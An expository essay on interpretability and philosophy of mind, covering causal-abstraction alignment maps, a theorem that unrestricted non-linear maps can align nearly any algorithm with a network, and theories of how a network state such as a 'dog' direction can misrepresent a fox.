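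An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the results. The four objects are A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and otherwise 0, and B₂ is defined the same way for A₃ and A₄. The answer C is 1 ("yes") if B₁ = B₂.

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand has four inputs, two layers of four hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit and the output apply the function ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0. The first hidden layer takes the difference within each pair in both directions:

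h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

Let d₁ = h₁ + h₂ and d₂ = h₃ + h₄, so that d₁ is 0 if the first pair matches and d₂ is 0 if the second pair does. The second hidden layer and the output are then:

k₁ = ReLU(d₁ − d₂), k₂ = ReLU(d₂ − d₁), k₃ = d₁, k₄ = d₂

y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

To translate, we read B₁ as 1 if h₁ = h₂, B₂ as 1 if h₃ = h₄, and C as 1 if y = 0. No part of the algorithm corresponds to the second hidden layer.

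For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), the first hidden layer is (0, 0, 1, 0). That translates as B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0, which is correct because only the first pair matches. The second hidden layer is (0, 1, 0, 1). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above 0, so the network's answer is "no".

Next, we take h₃ and h₄ from the run on (1, 1, 0, 0), where the second pair matches and both units are 0, and patch them into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0). The first hidden layer becomes (0, 0, 0, 0), every later unit is 0, and the answer flips to "yes". The algorithm also gives "yes" when B₂ is held at 1 while B₁ is 1.

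One successful patch proves little, but this network is small enough to check every case. When the inputs are 0 or 1, d₁ and d₂ can each only be 0 or 1, even after a swap, so four cases cover every run and every patch of this kind.

| d₁ | d₂ | k₁ + k₂ | 0.99 × (k₃ + k₄) | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | no |
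| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | yes |

The last row shows why the two final weights have to be −0.99 and not +0.99. With the positive sign, an input such as (1, 0, 1, 0) would give an output of 1.98, which is wrong. The run and the patch we just worked through would still have come out right, so we could not have found the mistake from them.

### Alignment maps

Training rarely produces anything this tidy. In an earlier study, *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2024), Geiger and other co-authors examined a network that had learned a version of the equality task. They found no separate groups of neurons for the two comparisons, but they did find the comparisons after rotating the activation space.

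For example, suppose two neurons hold a + b and a − b, where a and b are the quantities the algorithm uses. When a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Neither neuron holds a, but half their sum is a and half their difference is b. To set a to 5, its value in another run, we convert the activations into a and b, replace 3 with 5, and convert back. The neurons then hold 6 and 4.

An alignment map does this translating. It turns a layer's activations into an equal number of new coordinates, and it must be reversible so that researchers can convert the coordinates back into activations after a swap. They assign some of the coordinates to each variable of the algorithm and leave the rest unused. In distributed alignment search, they then train the map to make the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps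 in a separate test set for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Geiger and colleagues hold that a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system under some such translation. This principle, which they call "no computation without abstraction", doesn't limit how complicated the translation may be.

### The theorem

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a limit the requirement is nearly empty. Take any task, any algorithm that solves it, and any network that meets five assumptions. Some alignment map then makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, for all swaps of values that arise from actual inputs. The assumptions are:

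- The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Texts and digital images satisfy this.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- From every layer, each possible answer is within reach, in the sense that some activations there would make it the network's clear first choice.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a neuron in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
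- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that these assumptions are mild. For instance, they prove that a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with random initial weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding. They concede that the third assumption can fail, because some models cannot make every word in their vocabulary the top choice, but they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

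The last assumption limits the result. Nobody can use the theorem to find a chess program in a network that adds. But researchers who ask which algorithm a network uses usually know already that it solves the task, and want to know how. The equality task has a second solution, for example. With inputs of 0 and 1, comparing A₁ with A₃ and A₂ with A₄, and then comparing the results, always gives the same answer as the original algorithm. So a network that meets the assumptions implements both, and has a state for whether the first and third objects match as well as one for whether the first and second do. (Rival rules such as Kripke's quus, which give different answers on untested inputs, raise a separate problem.)

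The theorem does not apply to the hand-built network, because the network breaks the second assumption. The inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) both produce (0, 0, 1, 0) in its first hidden layer. From that layer on, no map can recover whether the first object matches the third, so no map can find the rival algorithm. Discarding information therefore rules out some algorithms. However, two inputs still count as distinct under the theorem even if their activations differ only in the tenth decimal place.

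### How the proof works

Suppose a network solves the equality task and keeps all its inputs distinct, but has no visible comparisons inside. The proof constructs a map that makes the network appear to run the original algorithm.

Since a layer's activations differ for every input, they identify the input, at least in principle. We can therefore assign new coordinates to each state that arises, so that any one coordinate is enough to identify the whole state. There are always enough values to do this, because the states are countable and the real numbers are not. If one coordinate belongs to B₂, we use its value to look up the input and work out what B₂ should be for that input.

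Now we swap B₂'s coordinate from (1, 1, 0, 0) into the run on (1, 1, 1, 0). The result is a combination that no input produces, with one input's serial number in B₂'s place and another's everywhere else. We haven't yet decided which activations this combination translates back into. The algorithm outputs "yes" with these values, so we choose activations that make the network output "yes" too. We can always find a set we haven't used, because if one set makes "yes" the clear first choice, so do the uncountably many sets close enough to it. Sutter and colleagues repeat the construction layer by layer until the network's output matches the algorithm's after every combination of swaps.

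This result goes further than Putnam's, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. The translated network has a separate component for each variable, and it gives the right answers in counterfactual cases too, so the requirements Chalmers added don't exclude it. But in the hand-built network, we changed two activations and the later layers worked out the new answer, whereas in the proof, whoever builds the map works out the new answer from the algorithm and then picks activations that will produce it.

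### What training can find

A map that provably exists may still be impossible to find. Sutter and colleagues call their construction a form of extreme overfitting because it requires perfect information about the network's states and its later computation. They therefore tested how well ordinary training could learn such a map.

They began with a small network that had learned the equality task for objects described by four numbers each, with more than 99% accuracy. They compared a map that leaves the neurons as they are, linear maps that only rotate or reflect the activation space, and non-linear maps made from a reversible neural network, whose size they could vary. Where the network seemed to make its comparisons depended on the choice of map. With linear maps, the algorithm that compares both pairs matched the network much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, which would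 suggest that the comparisons take place early on, but with a large non-linear map the match was nearly perfect in every layer.

An algorithm that copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, about what guessing achieves on a yes-or-no task. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their non-linear map was too small, because further tests suggested that the hidden states do identify the first object. This algorithm also seems harder to map than the others, because the right answer after a swap depends on whether the new first object equals the old second one, and passing on a "yes" or "no" from an earlier comparison isn't enough.

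With the most complex map, the small network reached over 80% on the algorithm that compares both pairs before any training, when its weights were still random. This was the best of five runs. As training went on, simpler maps gradually caught up.

The results for language models are more striking. In the indirect-object task, a sentence introduces two people, say Juana and Kristi, and later has Kristi giving something to someone. The model should continue with "Juana". Sutter and colleagues looked for an algorithm with one internal variable, the order in which the names appear, in four Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters.

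Only the two larger models learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size. The alignment was worse for the two smallest models after full training, perhaps because their internal states had become too similar for the map to separate.

The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task. They can still score 100% because the score measures what happens after researchers make a swap, when the map can send the model into states that produce the right names. Without a swap, a reversible map has no effect, because translating a state and translating it straight back leaves it unchanged. So no map could make an untrained model complete an ordinary sentence correctly. The perfect score is good evidence that a powerful enough map can itself produce a high score.

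The 410-million-parameter model began to be able to do the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect as training progressed. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance did.

### Which maps should count?

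The last result is a reason to consider allowing only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and they seem to distinguish a trained model from an untrained one. Later parts of the network can also easily extract any information that a weighted sum can extract, so a linear map is more likely to pick out states that the network itself can use.

But the restriction assumes something about how networks encode information, which is one of the things researchers hope to discover. Some networks use non-linear codes. Geiger and colleagues describe work by Csordás and colleagues (2024), who trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences of symbols. They found codes in which a vector's direction gives the symbol and its order of magnitude gives the symbol's position. A linear map cannot separate the two. Other apparent counterexamples are less clear. Language models seem to arrange the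 days of the week in a circle, but a circle lies in a plane, and a linear map can pick out the plane. As of 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model encoded a causal variable non-linearly.

Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on which variable researchers look for. In Othello-GPT, linear probes failed to find the colour of each disc but found whether it belonged to the player about to move. A failed linear search might therefore mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm, that it encodes the variables non-linearly, or that the researchers have described the variables in the wrong terms.

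Linearity doesn't exclude every false positive either. The patch through an idle unit that Makelov and colleagues described used a linear direction. Sutter and colleagues also found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that training the maps had put part of the solution into them. They lean somewhat towards the linear hypothesis but say that they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

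A more flexible proposal is to allow any map but penalise complexity, as researchers had already tried with probes. Besides using Hewitt and Liang's random-tag controls, they plotted accuracy against the probe's complexity, or counted the bits needed to describe both the probe and its errors. Sutter and colleagues think that the probing debate never settled how much complexity is too much, and that research on alignment now has the same problem. They argue that linear maps may miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, that unrestricted maps will find nearly any algorithm, and that no principle determines how much complexity to allow between these extremes. They advise deciding case by case.

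That may be too pessimistic, because researchers can compare the complexity of maps without setting a fixed threshold. In the 410-million-parameter model, a perfect alignment took a large map before training and a much smaller one afterwards, so training changed the network in a way that suits this algorithm. To show that the network uses this algorithm rather than a rival, researchers would also need to find that the rival's map doesn't shrink as much.

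### Predicting what the network does next

Another way to restrict maps is to require that they work on inputs unlike those used to find them. In their main experiments, Sutter and colleagues found maps that worked on new test examples. But when they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low on the indirect-object task. The ordinary test set had not exposed this problem because the same names appeared in the training and test data. A map that had found a state for the order of the names should have worked for any names, as long as the network encodes their order in the same way.

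Geiger and colleagues put most weight on this kind of test. They imagine a child who succeeds at the equality task with shapes and faces. If the child uses the algorithm with two comparisons and can tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed with shapes and arrows too. If the child fails, we should conclude that the state corresponding to B₂ represents, at best, sameness within some limited domain.

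They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used linear maps to locate causal variables inside language models and then predicted how the models would behave on altered versions of a task. In one example, the task is to judge whether a price lies between two numbers, and researchers can alter it by changing the currency from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira. According to Geiger and colleagues, the models tended to answer correctly when they had matched the new input to the existing algorithm. The internal variables therefore helped predict behaviour on unfamiliar inputs where other methods could fail. This is much better evidence for an algorithm than a high score on familiar inputs, because a map that only stores answers has none for the new cases.

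Even a genuine alignment holds only over some range of inputs. We verified the hand-built network's alignment for inputs of 0 and 1, where every step and every swap matched the algorithm. Now suppose the input is (1, 0, 0.001, 0). Both pairs differ, so the answer should be "yes". But d₁ is 1 and d₂ is 0.001, so the output is 0.999 − 0.99 × 1.001, or about 0.008. This is above 0, so the network's answer is "no". The network fails when one difference is far smaller than the other, and more testing on inputs of 0 and 1 would not have revealed this.

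Geiger and colleagues expect simple, general algorithms to predict well in new cases, because learning systems tend to favour compact solutions. They cite work by Nanda and others on networks that first memorise their training examples, then gradually replace the memorised answers with a general method. This is only a tendency, so researchers still have to check whether a particular network has made the change.

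### Could abstraction still be enough?

Geiger and colleagues know about the theorem but are still inclined to accept abstraction under any translation as sufficient for implementation. Their argument starts from the philosopher James Woodward's influential account of explanation, in which explaining an event means identifying what makes a difference to it, saying what would have happened if things had been different, and showing how one could in principle control it. Abstraction provides all of this, because we can use it to identify which manipulation of the network corresponds to changing "same shape" to "different shape" and to predict what the network will then do. The manipulations are also modular, so we can change one variable and leave the others as they were.

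On this view, the theorem could even be good news. Geiger and colleagues compare it to results on internal models, which show that any agent that behaves successfully in a certain way must have a corresponding internal structure. Similarly, any network that performs a task would be controllable through the concepts of an algorithm for that task. They find it hard to see what more we could ask for if we only want to explain one precisely defined behaviour.

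They test this view on a circuit that many people would say does not implement the equality algorithm. The circuit has two internal variables: D₁, which compares the first pair of inputs, and D₂, which computes the final answer from all four inputs in one step. The output copies D₂, and the circuit never uses D₁. We can still translate this circuit into the original algorithm by setting B₁ to D₁, and B₂ to 1 if D₁ = D₂ and 0 otherwise. For the input (1, 1, 1, 0), D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which matches the original algorithm.

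Setting D₁ to 1 would have no effect on the output by itself, so to set B₁ to 1 we also have to replace D₂'s function with one that compares only the third and fourth inputs. This amounts to rebuilding part of the circuit. Geiger and colleagues accept that this makes the vehicle of the representation very abstract, since it is no longer a neuron, a direction or even a set of states. They suggest thinking of it as the operation that puts the circuit into the required condition. On this view, they say, the circuit does represent whether the first pair matches, and it meets all of Harding's conditions.

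This is hard to reconcile with the condition of Use. Scrambling only D₁ leaves the circuit's answers exactly as good as before, and they change only if we also rebuild D₂. Perhaps the mechanism inside D₂ compares the first pair while computing the answer, but then that mechanism would be the better candidate for the representation. Simplicity doesn't exclude the translation either, since the translation needs only one extra comparison. Linearity does exclude it, because no weighted sum can compute whether two values of 0 or 1 are equal, but this reason is unrelated to D₁ being idle.

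The argument from control has a similar weakness. In the proof of the theorem, we can control the network because we know which activations lead to which answers, and we use the algorithm only to decide which answer we want. Someone who knows which piano key makes which sound can play any tune, but we wouldn't conclude that the piano contains the tune. The analogy with internal models doesn't help much, because those results are informative when they narrow down what could be inside a successful agent. The theorem doesn't narrow down which algorithm is in the network, because it applies equally to every algorithm that solves the task.

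Geiger and colleagues do not defend abstraction as sufficient for everything we want from an explanation. They value a notion of implementation that doesn't depend on how a system learns, but they agree that to predict what a system will do in new circumstances, the translation has to use vehicles native to how the system works. They also find it sensible to follow Nicholas Shea's 2007 proposal to make claims about representation only when the supposed representation plays a central part in how the system generalises. This seems the better standard for interpretability, where people usually want to know what a network will do in cases they haven't tested.

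Even a translation that meets this standard doesn't fully explain what the network's states represent. Geiger and colleagues say that B₂'s place in the algorithm makes it represent whether two faces have the same expression, but they assume from the start that A₃ and A₄ represent facial expressions. If the same two inputs came from two light switches, B₂ would have the same causal role inside the network but would represent, if anything, whether the switches are in the same position.

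## What fixes which concept a state represents, and when it is wrong?

If the same computation can concern faces or light switches, something other than the computation must determine what a state represents and explain how it can be wrong. Suppose an image network has a direction that is strongly active for photographs of dogs, and interventions confirm that the network uses it to produce the label "dog". The direction is also active for foxes at dusk, which the network labels "dog". The direction could represent dogs and be wrong about the foxes, or it could represent "dog or fox at dusk" and be right.

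Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the rival content joins two conditions with "or". Measuring information makes the problem worse. Suppose the direction is active for all 990 photographs of dogs and all 10 of foxes at dusk in a test set of 2,000, and for none of the other 1,000. Whether it is active carries 1 bit of information about "dog or fox at dusk", but only about 0.96 bits about "dog". The same happens in any other case, because a list of everything that activates a state always fits it at least as well as a narrower description does, so if the best fit determined the content, no state could be wrong.

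*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue for interpretability researchers, points out that a direction responding to two kinds of thing might look polysemantic when it has a single content and is sometimes wrong. For example, a direction that responds to dogs and foxes might represent only dogs. A commenter on the dialogue suggested that the researchers' tool may instead have found a slightly wrong direction, while the network's real dog detector ignores foxes. Researchers can check this by finding the direction with several different methods. If the response to foxes persists and affects the label, the philosophical problem of what the direction represents remains.

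### Must a representation be able to misrepresent?

Harding's third criterion, after Information and Use, is the possibility of error. She includes it because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. In one of her examples, a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that the model mistook "waltzes" for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if a state can represent a noun as a verb.

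On Harding's account, a state is incorrect if, when the later layers use it in the usual way, they process the input as though it had a property it lacks. This usually makes the output worse, and the worse output is what makes the state incorrect. To test for this, researchers could give the network a photograph of a fox at dusk and lower the activation along the dog direction to its normal level for other animals. If the task is to label dogs, the output improves. But suppose the same network controls an alarm that should sound whenever an animal that might kill hens comes near. Lowering the activation now wrongly silences the alarm, so by the same test the original state was correct. Harding's criterion therefore depends on a task with a measure of success, which she includes in her definitions.

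Baker and colleagues use a similar standard for brains. They imagine a brain area that responds in the same way to faces and to face-like objects such as electrical outlets. If correlation alone determined content, the area would represent "face or face-like object", but if its task is to identify other people, its response to an outlet is an error. They also explain how errors can arise from the format of the information. Activations might distinguish dogs from foxes at dusk in a way that only a complicated probe can read. If the later layers can only take a weighted sum of those activations, even the best weighted sum might misclassify some foxes.

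In *Representation in large language models*, the philosopher Cameron Yetman doesn't include misrepresentation in his conditions for representation. He requires that a state carry information about a feature in a form the system can exploit, that this information enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and that the state play a causal role in this behaviour. He argues that accuracy and success don't always go together. Someone who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well by staying on them. He adds that knowledge is a representational state even though it can't be false.

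The maps show that misrepresentation doesn't always cause failure, but Harding requires only that misrepresentation be possible. The highway map fits her view, since it misrepresents the side streets whether or not anyone drives down them. The point about knowledge is also weaker than it looks, because a state that amounts to knowledge could have been a false belief if the world had been different.

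Yetman's conditions don't settle whether our direction represents "dog" or "dog or fox at dusk", because the direction carries usable information about both and enables behaviour related to both. He can accept this because he stays neutral about what language models represent. He may still be right that we can recognise a representation without first asking how it could go wrong, but to say what a state represents, we need to know which of its responses are errors.

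### Information during learning

Fred Dretske made the best-known attempt to explain representation in terms of information. In his strict sense, a state carries the information that a dog is present only if, given the state and suitable background conditions, the probability of a dog is 1. A direction that is sometimes active for foxes doesn't meet this standard. According to Goldstein and Levinstein's summary in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Dretske's solution was that a state represents whatever it carried information about at the end of the learning period. If only dogs activated the state at that point, it is wrong when a fox activates it later.

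This seems to suit neural networks, since engineers can say when training ended and which photographs it used. But *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) locates the difficulty for Dretske's account at this step. Fodor objected that a fox at dusk would have set off the state during learning too, if the learner had met one. If we count what would have happened, the state never carried the information "dog". If we count only what did happen, it also carried the information "dog or unicorn". If we exclude the fox because a teacher would have corrected the response to it, the teacher's standard determines the content.

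Fodor's own proposal compares how the two responses depend on each other. A painted mule can set off someone's concept of a zebra, but only because zebras set it off. In the same way, the direction represents dogs if foxes activate it only because dogs do, and not the other way round. Researchers could test this by retraining the network until the direction stops responding to foxes at dusk, then checking whether it still responds to dogs. They could also remove the original network's response to dogs and check whether its response to foxes disappears too. But both responses might depend on a more basic response to fur and pointed ears. Fodor's test would then support the reading "furry thing with pointed ears", which is true of the fox, so responding to a fox would not be an error.

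### What the state is for

Teleosemantic theories start from a state's function. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping helps explain why animals with hearts survived, so pumping is its function. A heart that stops still has this function but fails to perform it. Ruth Millikan and others explain misrepresentation in the same way. If a state has the function of indicating dogs, its response to a fox is a failure, however often it happens. Like the heart's thumping, the response to foxes is a by-product that doesn't explain why the state exists.

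The theories disagree about how to describe the function. Toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Karen Neander holds that the toad's perceptual state represents something small, dark and moving, because evolution selected the state for responding to such things. Millikan starts from the mechanisms that use the state. Snapping benefits the toad only if it catches food, so on her account the state represents food.

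The two approaches differ on whether the direction misrepresents the fox. If the earlier layers respond to fur, pointed ears and four legs, Neander's approach suggests that the direction represents an animal with that appearance, so it represents the fox correctly. Millikan's approach suggests that the direction represents dogs and therefore misrepresents the fox, because the label "dog" succeeds only when a dog is present. Harding notes that theorists like Neander usually deny that an uncooperative environment, which would include poor light, produces misrepresentation. A complete description of the circuit wouldn't resolve the disagreement between the two approaches.

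Nicholas Shea's theory extends functions beyond biological evolution. A system has a task function if selection or learning has stabilised some robust behaviour, and a state represents the condition whose correlation with the state helps explain success at that task. For a network that has learned to label dogs, this favours saying that the state represents dogs rather than fur and ears. The correlation with dogs explains why the labels were right, while the response to fur and ears explains how the network produced them. Shea's version is probably the easiest to apply to artificial networks, because engineers have to write down a measure of success before they can train one.

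### What gradient descent selects for

Most networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. We can see what this does to the dog direction in a simplified case. Let a be the activation along the direction, and let the network give "dog" the probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2a))

The loss is −ln p if the photograph's label is "dog" and −ln(1 − p) if it isn't. The slope of the loss with respect to a is 2(p − y), where y is 1 for the label "dog" and 0 otherwise. A negative slope means raising the activation would reduce the loss. Suppose p is 0.9 for every photograph in the table.

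| Photograph | Label in the training data | Slope | Pressure on the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | dog | −0.2 | upwards |
| Fox at dusk | fox | +1.8 | downwards |
| Fox at dusk | dog (a labelling mistake) | −0.2 | upwards |

With 990 dogs and 10 correctly labelled foxes, the slopes add up to −198 + 18 = −180. If the earlier layers can't yet tell dogs from foxes, so that all the activations have to move together, training will raise the activation despite the foxes. The network then has the direction because of the dogs, while the foxes pushed training the other way. Under a teleosemantic theory, this pattern is needed for the activation on a fox to count as an error. If the people who labelled the photographs also mistook foxes at dusk for dogs, the foxes helped establish the direction, and the case that it represents "dog or fox at dusk" is much stronger.

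The hardest case is a training set without any foxes at dusk, because nothing in training counted for or against the response. In the comments on *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, one reader suggests looking at future selection, so that the response is a malfunction if its consequences will eventually lead to its removal. But this would make the content of today's state depend on whether somebody retrains the network next year. A better answer is that dogs, but not foxes, helped to explain the direction. This excludes foxes, but it can't separate dogs from furry things with pointed ears if the two always occurred together in training. Researchers would need to look for training photographs that show one without the other, such as dogs with floppy ears or foxes in daylight, and work out the slopes for those.

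It is also unclear which parts of a network can have functions. Another commenter points out that a network could recognise dogs by combining detectors that each respond to dogs and several unrelated things. Training would have selected the combination for recognising dogs without selecting any single detector for that purpose. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes the philosopher David Papineau's view that we should attribute content from the top down, starting with whole beliefs and desires. On that view, we can't assume that an individual direction has its own content.

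Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is close enough to natural selection to produce functions. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while gradient descent moves the weights towards lower loss, because both processes provide a standard of normal and abnormal performance. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière find it less clear that training involves the relevant kind of selection, but they add that on some prominent theories, including Shea's, learning is enough to produce functions.

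### Tracking dogs or predicting "dog"

The function is harder to identify in a language model, whose main training task is to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). A direction that is active for passages about dogs could still have a more specific function than lowering the loss. Natural selection also has a single measure of success, yet hearts and eyes have different functions because they contribute to it in different ways. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that representing the world could be a means of predicting text. For example, a model that has to continue a physics textbook would benefit from tracking some physics.

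However, what a text says can differ from what is true. In one story, a farmer sees a fox by the henhouse at dusk, mistakes it for a dog and tells his wife that the thief was a dog. A state that makes the model predict "dog" at the end of that sentence lowers the loss, even though the animal was a fox. If the farmer later finds red fur on the fence, the model will also predict the text better if it has kept track of the fox. Researchers could look for one state that follows the animal in the story and another that follows the farmer's belief. Changing the first should alter what the model predicts he will find on the fence, and changing the second should alter what it predicts he will tell his wife. Separate effects would show that the model tracks more than which word comes next, but the animal it tracks would still exist only in a text.

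*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) finds it difficult to identify a function in next-word prediction that involves the world outside the text, and reports that Coelho Mollo and Millière seem to agree. They see a better candidate in fine-tuning with human feedback, where people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. If the raters check the facts, a model asked what took the hens can no longer succeed by repeating the farmer's mistake and has to answer "fox", so its success depends on what happened.

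The strength of this argument depends on the raters. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the two stages of training as learning to predict text and then learning to tell people what they want to hear. If the raters believe the farmer, fine-tuning will favour his answer. Fine-tuning might also leave the dog direction unchanged and alter only how later layers use it. That could change the direction's content on Millikan's approach, where content depends on what uses the state, but probably not on Neander's, where it depends on what the state responds to. Researchers could check whether fine-tuning changed the direction or only its use by running the same farmer stories and interventions before and after fine-tuning.

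### An exact duplicate with no training

Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. The equivalent for networks is a duplicate whose weights were generated at random and happen to match a trained network's exactly. An ordinary copy of the file is different, because its weights still come from training. Every probe and intervention would give the same result on the random duplicate as on the original.

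If content depends on a history of selection, the original is wrong about the fox and the duplicate's state isn't about anything. *Making AI Intelligible* calls this an arguably bad result. Shea accepts it for a duplicate that has only just appeared. Landau and Keren explain that he thinks the duplicate's states can acquire content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from feedback. This helps more with a duplicate like Swampman than with a network whose weights will never change again.

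Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, object that a history lies outside the system and so can't affect what the system does. This is true, but it's also true of the heart, whose evolutionary history explains why it is there, not how it beats. The objection matters more if researchers only want to predict what a network will do. The original and the duplicate will behave identically, so the history doesn't improve predictions based on a complete description of the network as it is now. But the history may still be needed to say that labelling the fox "dog" is a mistake.

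### Expectations and inferences

Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya want the standard of correctness to be inside the system, so that it can discover its own errors. They don't think ordinary feed-forward networks, which pass activity in one direction from input to output, can meet this condition. Suppose such a network estimates people's ages from their wrinkles and classifies a young person with painted wrinkles as old. They argue that the network has correctly detected wrinkles and has no expectation about age that could turn out false. We could say the same about a network that detects fur and pointed ears in a photograph of a fox.

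Their alternative defines a concept by linked expectations. Salt looks white and tastes salty, so a system that identifies some white grains as salt should expect a salty taste. If it tastes them and they aren't salty, it has reason to withdraw the identification. They simulated a small network with units for salt and sugar. Extra "error units" become active when an expected sensation is missing or an unexpected one occurs, and they suppress the unit for the wrong substance.

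This is close to conceptual role theories, on which a state's content depends on what leads the system into it and what the system infers from it. Such theories can explain the fox case without appealing to history, and they give the duplicate network the same contents as the original. If the direction leads the system to predict that the animal in the dark will wag its tail and come when called, that prediction will be wrong about the fox. If the system predicts either a dog or a fox, "dog or fox at dusk" looks like the right content. Researchers could test this with a model that accepts several images by recording what it predicts, then showing it the same animal by torchlight and checking whether the dog direction becomes inactive when the fox is clearly visible.

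But the expectations need contents too. If the direction is linked to another state for barking, we have to ask whether that state represents only a dog's bark or also a fox's. It's also unclear which inferences help determine a concept's meaning. A person who wrongly believes that all dogs can swim still has beliefs about dogs, so not every inference someone draws can be part of what "dog" means.

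### Maps and structural correspondence

In structural theories, what a state represents also depends on its relations to other states, but those relations must match relations in the world. For example, a rat's place cells are nerve cells that are each most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be strongly connected. Some models of how rats plan routes use this arrangement like a map to find the shortest way to a goal.

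A network's states for animals might have a similar arrangement, with dogs close to wolves, a little further from foxes and a long way from trout. If this arrangement is a map of animal species, a photograph of a fox that produces a state in the dog region has produced a state in the wrong place. But that state may be in the right place if the map is of what animals look like, since a fox photographed at dusk can look like a dog.

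Correspondences of this kind are easy to find. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iwan Williams warns that a match might be a coincidence, or might exist only because the network tracks something else with the same structure. He therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence in a way that explains the system's success. *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)* presents this sort of account as one way a system can represent, not as a condition every representation must meet.

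An experiment by Patel and Pavlick (2022), described by Yetman, illustrates both the strength and the weakness of structure. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, all from a limited part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from elsewhere. The right name was among the model's three most likely answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when codes and names were paired at random. They then rotated the colours, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same, and the model scored 36%.

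The model seems to have used the relations, since it did much worse without them. But it did just as well when the same relations connected the names to different codes, so the relations can't determine which code goes with which name, and the examples had to supply that. In the same way, the dog direction needs some link to dogs besides its position among the other animal directions.

For the fox, the useful experiment would separate species from appearance, using animals such as thylacines, which looked rather like dogs but were marsupials. Researchers could ask the network some questions that depend on ancestry and others that depend on looks, then distort its arrangement of states and see which answers get worse. If only the answers about looks do, the network has been using a map of appearances.

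### Content as an explanatory gloss

Frances Egan denies that a scientific theory needs to find a natural relation that fixes a state's content. On her view, a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes, such as taking a weighted sum and comparing it with a threshold. Everyday contents like "dog" belong to a gloss that theorists add to explain how computing that function helps the system perform a task we care about. The same mechanism in different surroundings could compute the same function but need a different gloss.

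This explains why the fox is an error in a dog classifier but not in a henhouse alarm. The mathematics is the same in both, but we want to explain success at different tasks. Egan can also accept the duplicate, because it computes the same function and a researcher might find the same gloss useful. Her view fits the practice of researchers who name a direction "dog", use the name while it helps and change it when it misleads them.

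One gloss can still be better than another. If calling the direction "dog" predicts its effects on new tasks better than calling it "furry thing with pointed ears", researchers have a good reason to prefer "dog". But if content is only a gloss, it can't be an additional cause inside the network. Saying that the model labelled the fox "dog" *because* it represented a dog links the computation to the task, but the activations and weights cause the output. That link may be all interpretability researchers need, but many of them seem to claim more when they report what a model represents.

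### Having a concept of a dog

Even if the direction does represent dogs, it may not amount to the concept *dog*. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, starts from the idea that concepts separate the things they apply to from everything else and enable us to perform tasks. He therefore requires any part of a network that supposedly represents a concept to be active for instances of that concept. Removing or changing the part must also remove or change the concept's contribution to the network's predictions.

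He finds little evidence that single units meet both criteria. Bau and colleagues (2017) compared the image regions where units were active with the regions where people saw particular objects. They counted a match if the overlap was at least 4% of the union of the two regions, and even their best examples only reached about 30%. In a follow-up study, removing units reduced performance on the relevant classes by around 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case.

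One network had up to 37 units for "airplane". If these units are roughly redundant, removing any one of them would do little harm, but removing all of them might do more, so Freiesleben is wrong to infer that removing all of them would probably do little harm. His evidence counts against treating single units as representations of the concept, but it doesn't settle whether a direction across many units would be a better candidate.

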